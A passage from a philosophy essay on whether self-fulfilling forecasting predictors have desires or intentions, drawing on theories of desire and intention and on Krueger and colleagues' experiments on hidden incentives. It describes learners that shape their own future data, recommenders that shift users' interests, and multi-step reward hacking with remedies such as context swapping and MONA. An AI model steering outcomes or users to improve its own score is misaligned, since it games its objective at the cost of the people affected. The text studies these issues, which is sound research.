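Dennis Stampe objects to the belief-mediated theory with an example from tennis. A server who misses both serves commits a double fault and loses the point. Suppose a player believes that serving in a certain way will cause him to double fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes him serve in exactly that way. He is disposed to do something because he believes it will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want to double fault.

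A defender of the theory can point to the word "whatever" in its definition. Someone who wanted to double fault could hit both balls into the stands, and the nervous player isn't disposed to do that. But the example can be extended. Imagine a player so anxious that whenever he thinks of a way to double fault, whether through his grip, his stance or his toss, he becomes likely to do it. This player is disposed to use many different means to an outcome he dreads. The trouble is that his beliefs about means alarm him into acting, whereas Janet's beliefs about where to find mangoes guide her to them. (Theories that define desire by its function deal with this case more easily, since the function of the player's belief isn't to cause double faults.)

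A self-fulfilling forecast can look like the same kind of case. The machine that simulates itself simulating itself, for example, works its way from 0.4 down to 0.1. Near the end, it represents that announcing 0.1 will give the startup a 10% chance of success, and this leads it to announce 0.1. Like the nervous player, it acts because of a belief about the result, and so produces the result without wanting it.

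However, the intuition about the player depends largely on what else he wants. He has practised his serve, wants to win the point, and is annoyed when he loses it. His nervousness also interferes with his normal serving, whereas giving forecasts is the machine's normal operation. If a player calmly served into the net whenever he saw how to, and never regretted it, spectators would reasonably suspect that he wanted to lose.

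Suppose the machine comes to believe that the startup would have a 0.85 chance of success if nobody heard a forecast, instead of 0.4, but its beliefs about how investors react to each announcement stay the same. The layers of simulation then start at 0.85 and climb, and the outermost machine announces a number close to 0.9. If it had wanted the startup to fail, it would still have announced 0.1, because it has the same beliefs about the effect of that announcement. So the machine resembles the nervous player after all. Its belief about the effect of announcing 0.1 originally led it to make that announcement, but it didn't use the belief to work out how to make the startup fail.

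The score-maximising predictor compares forecasts before it announces one. This makes it more like a player who considers all his serves, picks the one most likely to miss, and picks again when the wind changes, behaviour that nerves would explain poorly.

### Dispositions that rarely show

The predictor that breaks ties in favour of fewer successes might never affect a founder by doing so, because two forecasts rarely have exactly the same expected loss outside invented examples. A glass can be fragile even if it is never struck, but it is less clear that a predictor can want startups to fail if it never does anything about it.

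Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, argues that desires differ from the dispositions of inanimate things. As Lauria and Deonna explain, Alvarez thinks that a desire must show itself. It could do so through an action, a remark, or a private state such as looking forward to something. Nobody would say that a man wants a holiday if he never thinks about holidays, never expects to enjoy one and never considers taking one. *Desires 2008* (2018), a blog summary of the chapter, quotes the thesis that a desire must have shown itself by the time someone has it.

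Under this condition, two copies of the same predictor could, strangely, have different desires. If only one has ever met a tie, that copy might want startups to fail while the other wants nothing, although both would give the same answer to every future question. A defender of the condition could reply that neither copy wants anything, because a setting that can go unused for years is more like fragility than like wanting a holiday. The belief-mediated theory treats the copies alike, which seems better for anyone who needs to predict their announcements.

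A disposition can also fail to show because something interferes with it. Packing around a glass *masks* its fragility, while a *fink* removes a disposition just as it is about to show. An operator who retrained a predictor whenever it was about to announce a damaging forecast would be a fink. Philosophers usually assume that masks and finks must be outside the object. If something in a glass's own structure stopped it from breaking, they would say the glass wasn't fragile. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts masks and finks should accept internal ones too.

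Internal masks would help explain conflicting desires. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and dispositions*, argues that one object can have conflicting dispositions, and that a person with conflicting desires has such dispositions. For example, someone may want coffee for the taste but also want to avoid it so that she can sleep. Even if she doesn't drink the coffee, she may still have wanted it.

A predictor can be in a similar position. Suppose its developers add a bonus of 0.01 to the quadratic score whenever a startup fails. Suppose also that a forecast of 1 would give the startup a 0.97 chance of success. Before the bonus, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a forecast of 0. The bonus is too small to outweigh the difference, so the predictor announces 1. Someone who saw only this forecast would have no reason to suspect that the predictor leans towards failure.

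An investigator could discover the leaning by varying how much a forecast of 1 raises the startup's chance. Without the bonus, the predictor switches from 0 to 1 as soon as that chance exceeds 0.95, but with the bonus it switches only at about 0.959. Between those figures, the bonus determines whether the founder probably fails or probably thrives.

If a mask can't be internal, this predictor has only one relevant disposition, to maximise the total of its score and bonus. On Ashwell's view, it can also have a weaker disposition towards failure that its disposition towards low losses usually masks. That fits how people talk about desires that are outweighed by stronger ones. Ashwell (2014) also suggests that recent work on dispositions undermines some of the assumptions behind objections to dispositional theories of desire.

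However, hidden dispositions are too easy to find if any imaginable change can count as a trigger. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, observes that without some limit, he would have a disposition to create universes, since he might create them if he turned into a suitable deity. He accepts Galen Strawson's rule that a disposition's trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Under this rule, we can't claim that a retrained predictor already favours success because it would do so if someone gave it the ability to search for promising forecasts.

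Milligan adds that a trigger can't include a change in the agent's beliefs about what is desirable. Gandhi might have killed people if he had come to believe that killing was desirable, but that doesn't mean he had a murderous disposition. Similarly, nearly any score-maximising predictor would favour success if its developers added a large enough bonus for it, but that is no evidence that it favours success now.

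Milligan also excludes changes in beliefs about which actions would work. This would undermine the test with contrary investors, because a predictor that would announce 0 if it came to believe that investors were contrary would have only a disposition to *acquire* a disposition to announce 0. Milligan cites Smith as treating this distinction as a quibble, and replies that it matters for judging character because it separates corrupt people from merely weak ones. It matters much less for the score-maximising predictor, which routinely revises its estimates of investors' reactions when it forecasts, so this part of Milligan's rule seems too strict for predictors.

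### A disposition with one outlet

Janet can get a mango in several ways, but the founder's predictor can only announce a number. Its disposition may seem too limited to count as a desire, because "whatever actions it believes likely" covers only a narrow range of actions in its case.

On Döring and Eker's account, a single kind of action can be enough for desire. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post about their work, explains that a person who desires an outcome must have at least one kind of action available that she doesn't think would be useless. The success-seeking predictor has one, announcing a number, and it chooses the number to suit the circumstances. It announces 1 to ordinary investors and 0 to contrary ones, and it also announces 0 to ordinary investors when the question is about failure. A person who can communicate only by blinking can likewise want many things and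 pursue them by blinking at the right moments.

Having only one outlet does make a system's desires harder to detect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a computer-controlled character in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The character's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. These different actions all pointed to the same goal, so an observer could identify it fairly easily from one episode. The founder's predictor gives one number per question, so an investigator would have to compare its answers across many reaction curves and wordings to learn as much.

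Other theories require something that outputs can't supply, however varied they are. In *What desire is*, Sinhababu (2005) proposes two conditions for desiring an outcome. The person must act when she believes an action can bring the outcome about, and changes in how likely she thinks it is must cause her pleasure or displeasure. If the outcome is a good score, the score-maximising predictor could meet something like the first condition, but its forecasts alone don't show whether it feels pleasure or displeasure when its expected score changes.

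Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that desire doesn't require such feelings. They find it conceivable that a desire to do her duty could move someone to act without giving her any pleasure. They also suggest that people could reasonably attribute desires to intelligent aliens before knowing whether the aliens were conscious. For someone persuaded by these examples, the fact that the score-maximising predictor may not feel anything is no reason to deny that it desires a good score.

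### Desires without dispositions to act

Some philosophers make the opposite complaint, that action-based theories deny desires to beings that have them. Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and seem to want some kinds of weather more than others. But they can't do anything, and Strawson stipulates that they "are not even disposed to behave in any way".

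A paralysed person isn't a counterexample because, as Milligan points out, they can still be disposed to try to move, and part of their frustration comes from having dispositions that can't lead to action. So it matters that the Weather Watchers are stipulated to lack even a disposition to try.

Döring and Eker respond that the Weather Watchers have no desires, because they could do nothing to satisfy them. The blog post on their work is more cautious. It compares the creatures' desires to a physical force that an equal and opposite force always cancels. Such a force might exist, but nobody would have reason to believe in it. The comparison shows that it would be hard to find out what the Weather Watchers want, but not that they want nothing. The creatures themselves might know that they were hoping for sunshine.

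Even if Strawson is right, his example doesn't show that the score-maximising predictor lacks desires. The Weather Watchers have desires without being disposed to act, so they can show only that such a disposition isn't *necessary* for desire. Excluding the predictor would require showing that the disposition isn't *sufficient*. Strawson's theory does exclude any predictor that isn't conscious, because it connects desire to pleasure and holds that all desire requires consciousness, but the theory needs an argument separate from the example.

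Timothy Schroeder gives a counterexample closer to ordinary life, in which someone wants a committee to decide in his favour *regardless of what he does*. If he persuades the members, he may get a favourable decision, but it will have depended on his efforts. No action seems suited to bringing about what he wants. The encyclopedia also mentions wanting never to have been born and wanting pi to be a rational number.

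One reply is that these are wishes rather than desires. That is plausible for pi, but harder to accept for Milligan's example of bereaved people, who want someone back while knowing that nothing they do can achieve it. Milligan concedes that grief usually comes with dispositions to act, though not in ways that help satisfy the desire. He therefore turns to a man who hopes, only for his friend's sake, that the friend's theory about a distant planet is correct. Nothing the man does could make the theory true, and he needn't be frustrated or disposed to do anything at all.

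David Wall replies that people with such desires do have dispositions to act, although moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. The man with the friend might do something to make the theory true if he came to believe he could. Schroeder's example is designed to resist this reply. The applicant might do many things if he foolishly believed they would help, but his desire for an independent decision doesn't seem to *consist* in being ready to do them. Milligan would also reject these dispositions, because they require a change in beliefs about which actions work.

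This disagreement matters for a consequence-blind predictor, which ignores its own influence. Suppose its program includes an instruction to favour the startup's success whenever a forecast can affect the result. On Wall's approach, the predictor could already be disposed to favour success, even though it never acts on the instruction. On Milligan's, it has at most a disposition to acquire that disposition. If the program contains no such instruction, even Wall's approach gives no reason to think the predictor has a hidden desire for the startup to succeed or fail.

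## Whether the selection has the history that function and learning theories require

Dispositional theories define desire by what an agent would do, whereas the function-based theories of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define a desire as a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction. A heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), Papineau gives the general rule that the purpose of A is to do B if A is present now because some past selection process favoured things that do B. That process can be learning as well as evolution, so a pigeon that presses a bar because pressing it has brought food has acquired a purpose.

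Papineau needs this history because a desire has many effects and people want only some of them. He imagines a woman whose recurring desire takes her to a certain spot in a park, but who can't tell whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere. For Papineau, she wants whichever past effect of the desire caused it to persist, though everyday psychology may leave the matter open. This view easily handles the nervous tennis player because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, causing double faults isn't the purpose of a belief about them.

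Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* emphasises that a thing can also have a function it can't perform. A blind eye, for example, still has the function of seeing. So a function-based theory can attribute a desire where there is no working disposition, and deny one where the disposition is perfectly reliable.

### What training kept, and why

The retrained predictor reliably announces 0.1. Its developers keep that number because about 10% of startups then succeed, and the success rate is about 10% because the predictor announced 0.1. The number therefore persists because of its own effects. Larry Wright's theory holds, roughly, that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. On that theory, the number would have the function of holding the success rate at 10%.

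*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) cites a counterexample to Wright's theory. A leaking hose can go unmended because its fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but the leak isn't *for* poisoning people. Papineau's stricter rule requires a process that favours things for having a certain effect. Refitting favours numbers only for matching the results, whether the success rate is high or low. It would keep 0.1 just as firmly if investors ignored forecasts and startups had a 0.1 chance anyway, and it keeps 0.9 where 0.9 is accurate. By Papineau's rule, then, the stored number is for matching the success rate, and the founders' failure is a side effect, like the thumping.

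Vanessa Kosoy's example is harder. In it, announcements of B always come true and announcements of A come true 99% of the time. B gradually takes over because of what announcing it causes. But the process is more like one-way mutation than natural selection, because each round 1% of the As turn into Bs and no B turns back. A trait can spread that way without benefiting its carriers. Announcing B would probably have the function of producing B under Wright's theory, but probably not under Papineau's.

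The predictor that keeps a list of forecasts and their average scores has a different history. Suppose it comes to announce 1 because that forecast makes investors enthusiastic, and their support gives startups a 0.96 chance of success. The habit of announcing 1 survived because it scored well, partly by making startups succeed. Its function is to score well, and the startups' success is a means to that.

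The answer could be different for a more complex system. Papineau notes that natural selection favours passing on genes, but people want warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, which usually went along with passing on genes in the past. Similarly, a large network trained on its scores could acquire an internal state that pushes startups towards success, because success had usually gone with good scores. By Papineau's rule, that state could be a desire for success, even though the score never rewarded success as such. The retrained predictor could not acquire such a state, because its training never returns the effects of a forecast as reward.

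Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in their training requirements. They allow developers to train a predictor to answer questions about consequences, but they rule out selecting one because its use would make some outcome happen, even if the training signal contains only *predicted* effects.

### Desire as what drives learning

Fred Dretske proposed that an animal's desires determine which events reinforce its behaviour. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a complete theory of desire:

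To desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

In reward-based learning, a system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and the difference makes it more or less likely to repeat what it just did. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats an example from Arpaly and Schroeder about Juan, a beginner who steps back as his dance partner approaches. The partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to repeat the step, and the smile, or the approval behind it, is something he desired.

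The predictor that keeps average scores learns in much this way. Suppose its average for announcing 1 is −0.10. It announces 1, the startup succeeds, and the score is 0, which is 0.10 better than expected, so the average rises a little. The reward is the outcome's agreement with the forecast rather than the startup's success, since after a forecast of 0 the startup must fail for the score to be better than expected. On Schroeder's theory, this predictor desires at most a good score. If its developers added a bonus for success, each success would increase the reward regardless of the forecast, and there would be some reason to say that the predictor wants startups to succeed.

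Retraining does not give the predictor the history that function and learning theories require. Its developers give it the correct answer (31% succeeded) instead of grading the answer it gave, and its output changes to that number.

On the original theory, a desire is for whatever the reward system would treat as a reward when it arrived. Pober wants to identify desire with *expected* reward instead. For example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and expects to hate them, but she tries some at a dinner party and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, while Pober's implies that she wants them only once her brain predicts that they will be good. A predictor that gets a bonus for success would be in Marge's position if its data did not yet include a successful startup. It would already want success on the original theory, but on Pober's it would start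 to want success when its averages began to reflect the bonus.

Learning-based theories are the least intuitive of the main theories of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on these theories, a creature could count as desiring sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects to his step from reinforcement to reward. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people deserve or knowingly work for, and a learning signal needn't be either. This objection matters for machines because programmers call a number "reward" before anyone has shown that the machine wants it.

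de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, separates two jobs that people expect reward to do. One is to provide the signal that updates a mind, and the other is to be what the mind tries to achieve. In the predictor with the list, the score does both, because it updates the averages and the predictor then picks the forecast with the best average. It doesn't do both in every system that learns.

Developers often stop training a system before they release it, which leads to another odd result. Schroeder holds that to desire something is to be organised so that representing it would contribute to a reward signal. Once the predictor's averages are fixed, nothing in it produces reward signals, so on his theory it would lose its desire for a good score while it went on announcing 1. Function-based theories avoid this, because stopping the training doesn't change why the disposition is there. This counts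 in their favour here, since a person who could no longer learn from rewards but still went to the fridge when hungry would surely still want lunch.

### How much learning an agent needs

Dretske also made learning a condition of action. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets acts when it pecks, since an internal state came to cause the pecking partly because that state correlates with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, satisfies the same conditions, though nobody would call it an agent. Its internal states correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation.

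Butlin therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to what outputs are good for, and holds that a system without this kind of history, such as the heart, can have a function but not a goal. An agent must learn from information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and this learning must promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. For example, a program might learn to make a move that gains nothing immediately but makes a high score possible later.

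The founder's predictors do badly by this standard. Butlin excludes systems that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems, where a player finds out which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the player faces next. The predictor with the list is one of these systems, because its forecast to one founder doesn't change the situation it faces with the next. Butlin also excludes a planner that uses a model supplied by its programmers, because it hasn't learned.

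This seems too strict for the predictor with the list. Butlin cares about later inputs because an agent exploits the effects of its outputs, and the predictor does exploit an effect when it announces 1 and investors respond, though only within one round. If it issued weekly forecasts to the same investors and learned from its total score over the year, it would fully meet Butlin's condition without obviously becoming a different sort of thing.

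### Krueger's experiments on hidden incentives

Whether training rewards influence can be hard to tell from the training code. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could do better by changing the data they later receive. For instance, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can score well by learning to predict its readers or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the data *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up this behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training.

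In their first "unit test", which has no users, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction is 0 for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is not random on the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but lowers the error on the next.

In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

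| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point in the next round, so always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5. The learners were trained only on immediate reward, so they should have defected. With ordinary training they did, and they also passed the first test.

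The results changed when the experimenters added an outer loop, population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at intervals the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations with short intervals often failed both tests, although their own training was as short-sighted as before. A learner that cooperated improved its own later situation, so it scored well in the program's comparisons, and the program copied it.

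This is the clearest case so far of a disposition that survived because of its later effects. But each learner in the second test was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. It had the right history for a function, but it had nothing that could represent the future, and its score only determined whether the program copied it, so on Schroeder's theory it desired nothing. Papineau's theory does not require us to say it had a desire either, because he contrasts people, who use information to choose means to their goals, with insects that run mostly on fixed routines, and the learner was simpler than an insect.

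Krueger and colleagues expected the outer loop to work by rewarding longer stretches of behaviour, but cooperation also appeared when the program compared learners after every step. They suggest that a learner's present move correlates with its previous one, so cooperators tend to be in the good situations that cooperation creates. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a standard reward-learning method, with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. It learned mainly to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs. They had to choose its starting conditions carefully to get this result, but it shows that setting the weight on future reward to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

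Their remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, though it still reached about 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval. Swapping still lets a learner affect its environment but stops the program from keeping the learner because of those effects, which is the difference that matters on a function-based theory.

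Shuffling the predictors wouldn't help the founder. In Krueger's tests the reward comes a step later, when the learner is in a different environment, but a forecast to investors changes the outcome on which the predictor is scored. If the company with twenty copies of its predictor moved them among groups of founders, it would still keep the copies that settled at 0.95, because they have a low loss with any group.

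Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Some change in the audience was therefore built in, and they tested whether the outer loop would increase it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. When learners with the same accuracy were compared, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than those trained without it if accuracy was above about 60%, and less if it was below. Swapping learners between audiences didn't reduce the change, perhaps because the audiences had become so different that a learner fitted to one no longer suited the next.

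The unit tests are convincing evidence for the mechanism because they are simple. The recommender is weaker evidence because the pattern held only when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses a series of steps to collect reward its designers didn't intend. The agent is trained on one step at a time, with an overseer approving steps based on their expected later effects. For a public forecast, training on single steps alone would again not help, because the forecast's influence on the outcome and its score both count as part of the same step. Using the overseer's approval would help, since it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, but the predictor would then learn the overseer's opinion of startups instead of how startups fare.

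Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, ran a field experiment on a short-video platform. A campaign that promoted certain content revealed a high demand for it, and the recommender learned from the resulting data. After the campaign, the recommender reinforced the usage habits that the campaign was meant to weaken. This confirms that a live system can retrain itself on behaviour that recommendations caused. It doesn't show an incentive to change users, because the campaign changed them first.

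*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents that succeed at goals with several stages must have learned a model of how their actions change the world. It also proves that a short-sighted agent can behave optimally without its behaviour revealing anything useful about those effects. So a short-sighted predictor's good scores are no evidence that it represents the outcomes it causes, as Schroeder's theory requires it to.

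### Two predictors with different pasts

Suppose one company lets a predictor announce forecasts to founders and learn from its scores. A second company trains a network to copy the first predictor's answers. After both companies stop training, the two predictors give every founder the same forecast.

Butlin discusses a similar pair, in which one system learned by reinforcement and the other learned from a record of the first one's behaviour. He counts only the original as an agent, because the usefulness of its outputs helped to shape its learning, while the copy learned only to match the record. Papineau's rule similarly implies that if the first predictor wants good scores, the copy doesn't, because the copy's answers were selected for matching the first predictor's. Papineau accepts that designed things have purposes too, so the copy might get one from its engineers. Whether it wants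 good scores would then depend, oddly, on what they intended. The belief-mediated dispositional theory treats the two predictors alike if they have the same beliefs.

Many philosophers think verdicts like Papineau's refute function-based theories. Their usual example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical double of a person that forms by chance from loose molecules. It would walk and talk like the original, but function-based theories imply that it would have no beliefs or desires because it has no history of selection. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes her earlier statement that such a being would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions". Butlin agrees that it wouldn't at first be an agent.

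Papineau admits that most philosophers find this absurd, and that it counts against his theory to some extent. He replies that he is proposing a scientific reduction of desire, not analysing the everyday concept. Reducing liquids to matter whose molecules cohere without long-range order similarly overturns the everyday judgement that glass isn't a liquid. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he goes further and denies that the example is even the start of an objection. But he accepts that a reduction can overturn a few everyday judgements only if it agrees with most of the others. People have few settled judgements about what predictors want, so for predictors the theory has to rely on its success with people and animals.

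Another common defence is that Swampman is fictitious and the theory concerns only real organisms. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this fails because a version of the objection needs only real organisms. *Functions and mental representation* uses a variation of the objection, based on modern genetics, to reject theories that rest on evolutionary history. The defence is weaker still for software, since engineers can train one system to copy another's behaviour.

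A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, proposes a version of teleosemantics that doesn't require an actual history. On this version, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they make sense as optimised to fit the world, much as a grandmaster's moves make sense as attempts to win. By that standard, both predictors want good scores, but so does anything else whose outputs are well explained by a wish for good scores. This version therefore differs little from Dennett's theory.

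If their companies resumed training and investors began acting against the predictions, the first predictor would adapt, while the second would go on copying the old answers. Their histories are therefore good evidence of how further training would change them, even for someone who thinks that what a predictor wants now depends only on its present state. As long as neither is trained further, a founder has the same chance of success whichever company she asks.

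## Whether a self-fulfilling forecast is a belief or an intention

If the predictor wants something, its forecast might itself be a kind of intention, with no separate desire behind it. Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by *direction of fit*: a belief is meant to match the world, while a desire is meant to make the world match it. The forecast of 0.9 matches the startup's 90% chance of success, but only because investors read the forecast and reacted.

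Anscombe illustrated the difference between an intention and a belief with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both papers say "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. His list is fine and his mistake is in what he did, but the detective should cross out "butter" because her record is wrong. So two papers with the same words can differ in what someone should correct when the basket doesn't match.

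Now suppose the man can read the detective's notes and buys whatever she writes. Her notes will always be right, so comparing them with the basket can't show whether they are a record of his purchases or a shopping list. The same is true of a self-consistent forecast, because Anscombe's test requires a mismatch and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 don't produce one.

Other forecasts do produce mismatches. When 31% of startups succeed after a forecast of 0.4, the developers change the retrained predictor's number, just as the detective would change her record. The score-maximising predictor announces 1 and keeps that forecast even though it estimates that the chance of success is now 0.95. Nobody treats a record that way, but a shopper doesn't treat a list that way either, because the predictor would switch from 1 to 0 if investors became slightly harder to impress.

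Michael Smith distinguishes the two states by what they tend to do. As with Janet and the mango, contrary evidence tends to end a belief, while a desire tends to persist and move its owner to try something else. In the founder's case, suppose a predictor has settled on 0.9 and then learns that a fault has kept the forecast from reaching any investors, so the startup's chance is 0.4. The predictor should move to 0.4 if the 0.9 was a belief, but if it was a desire, the predictor should keep to 0.9 and try to get the forecast to investors some other way.

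Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, prefer Anscombe's version because it concerns what makes a state mistaken and not just what the state tends to cause. A stubborn man who looks at the margarine and still believes it is butter has a bad belief, not a desire for butter, which gives some support to this preference. Konek and Levinstein don't use direction of fit to *define* belief and desire, which seems wise because the score-maximising predictor's announcement behaves like neither a record nor a list.

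### Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations

J. David Velleman argued in 1989 that an intention is a special kind of belief. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains Velleman's view with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. Velleman thinks that agents also have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. This gives Tamsin some extra motivation to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to expect that she will stay up, the extra motivation can be enough to make her stay up. If she had come to expect that she would go to bed, she would have done that instead.

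Tamsin's expectation is a belief, and once she has it she has evidence for it, because she knows that such expectations tend to come true. But it also functions as a decision, and according to Velleman it is her decision.

Before Tamsin forms an expectation, she knows that either one she could form would turn out to be right. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, the "freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong". He thinks people have it even when their evidence proves what will happen. In one of his examples, a doctor tells a nurse where to take a patient. The doctor might have conclusive evidence about where the patient will end up, including evidence about what he is going to say. He would still have been right if he had named a different room, because the nurse would have taken the patient there. Velleman thinks people mistake this freedom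 for a gap in the causal order. In *Free Will XV*, Holton contrasts the two by saying that the present state of the world may allow only one future and still leave more than one way to describe that future correctly.

A predictor that knows how investors react has epistemic freedom over 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Even if its developers could prove from its code that it will announce 0.1, announcing 0.9 would also have been correct. But the predictor can't correctly announce 0.4, just as Tamsin can't correctly expect to go to bed if she is stuck in her armchair. The retrained predictor has no epistemic freedom in Velleman's sense, because he requires the agent to *know* that each of the incompatible beliefs would be true if the agent formed it.

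James Joyce and Jenann Ismael hold a variant of this view, on which a decision is a belief about itself. They compare this belief to the statement "I hereby promise", which makes itself true without anyone else's help. If the predictor believed "I am deciding to announce 0.9", that belief might likewise be its decision. But the variant covers only the decision, because the startup's 90% chance still depends on the investors, who could ignore the forecast.

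### Why the insomniac doesn't intend to stay awake

Some self-fulfilling beliefs are clearly not intentions. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, describes an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he realises this, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

Velleman therefore requires the expectation to be motivated by a desire that it come true. He also requires it to represent itself as self-fulfilling and as motivated by that desire. If the insomniac were a night watchman who wanted to stay awake, and had convinced himself for that reason that he wouldn't sleep, it would be much more natural to say that he intended to stay awake.

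The retrained predictor that has settled at 0.1 is further from having an intention than the insomniac is, because nothing in it represents the effect of its forecast. The machine that simulates itself simulating itself is closer to the insomniac because it represents that effect, but it did not arrive at 0.1 because it wanted the result.

The score-maximising predictor fails for a different reason. Velleman's theory is about expectations, and the predictor doesn't expect what it announces. It announces 1 while it estimates the startup's chance of success at 0.95. Its developers could remove this discrepancy by restricting it to self-consistent forecasts, of which 0.1 and 0.9 would tie for the best score. Its announcement would then match its estimate, but it would still want a good score and not the startup's success or failure.

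Velleman's account gives a possible reply, since Tamsin's desire to know what she is doing is just as general. She can satisfy it by expecting to read and then reading, or equally well by expecting to sleep and then sleeping. A desire for a good score can likewise be satisfied whether the founder succeeds or fails. But Tamsin also has some motivation to read and some to sleep, and the general desire only tips the balance between them. Without those motives, she would read or sleep only because she had predicted it. The predictor has no such motives about startups, so it seems a stretch to say that it intends one to fail.

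A predictor could meet all of Velleman's conditions. Suppose one that can announce only self-consistent forecasts has a desire for success, as the belief-mediated theory defines desire. It works out that announcing 0.9 would give the startup a 90% chance, that this is the best chance available, and that it will therefore announce 0.9. Its forecast is an accurate expectation. The predictor represents it as self-fulfilling, and its desire for success explains why it settled on this forecast and not on 0.1. (Strictly, it wants the startup to succeed, not to have a chance of exactly 0.9, so its desire only roughly matches what it forecasts.)

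The predictor met the conditions only because it already had a desire. Someone who doubts that it wants the startup to succeed will also doubt that a desire motivated its forecast. Velleman's theory can't resolve this doubt, because it only describes what a forecast becomes when the right desire motivates it.

### Two objections to Velleman

The philosopher Roderick Long agrees with Velleman that people can get true beliefs either by fitting their beliefs to the facts or by fitting the facts to their beliefs. But in a review of Velleman's *Practical Reflection*, Long (1992) denies that the second method gives people knowledge. The evidence for a self-fulfilling expectation exists only once someone has formed it, so they must form it without justification, even if they gain the justification at the same instant.

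Long also denies that a single state can have both directions of fit towards the same thing. When a diner tells a waiter "I'll have the salad", Velleman interprets this as one utterance that both shapes the future and describes it, while Long interprets it as an order and then a prediction that relies on the order. Long's analysis suits the predictors well, because engineers can separate the two parts. The success-seeking predictor estimates what would follow each forecast and ranks those results, and its developers could delete the ranking without changing the estimates.

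Long also claims that a belief can be *true* only if it conforms to a reality that was already there, which seems too strong. When the predictor announces a 0.1 chance of success to each of a hundred founders and about ten succeed, the forecast was correct by any ordinary standard, whatever caused the result. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, seems right that a state is a belief only if its correctness depends on whether the thing believed is so, and that this is possible even when the belief caused it to be so.

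Fernandes's main objection is that Velleman, Joyce and Ismael all implicitly assume that people can believe at will. Once Tamsin believes that she will stay up, she may be justified in believing it, but this doesn't explain how she could come to believe it. Holton reports an example from Rae Langton that shows the difficulty. A box contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. You know that any answer would be right, yet it is hard to see how you could start believing that the card is green.

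A program can easily start by writing "green" or 0.9 into its memory because that option came first on a list, but it is harder to say whether what it has written is a belief. If the program would write 0.9 whatever it knew about investors, it would be more like a dial that someone had turned to 0.9. The case for belief is much better if the program stores 0.9 only when its estimates show that 0.9 would be correct, and drops it when they no longer do.

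Fernandes prefers to explain the appearance of freedom partly by ignorance, drawing on Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan. Tamsin seems free because she doesn't yet know what she will decide, and this account doesn't require her to be able to form beliefs without evidence. A predictor is also in a sense ignorant of its answer until it has finished computing, as Maxwell pointed out about the Predict-O-Matic, but so is a pocket calculator in the middle of a long division. As Fernandes says, ignorance can be only part of the explanation. The other part is a set of options to decide between, which the calculator lacks.

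### Knowing that any answer would be right

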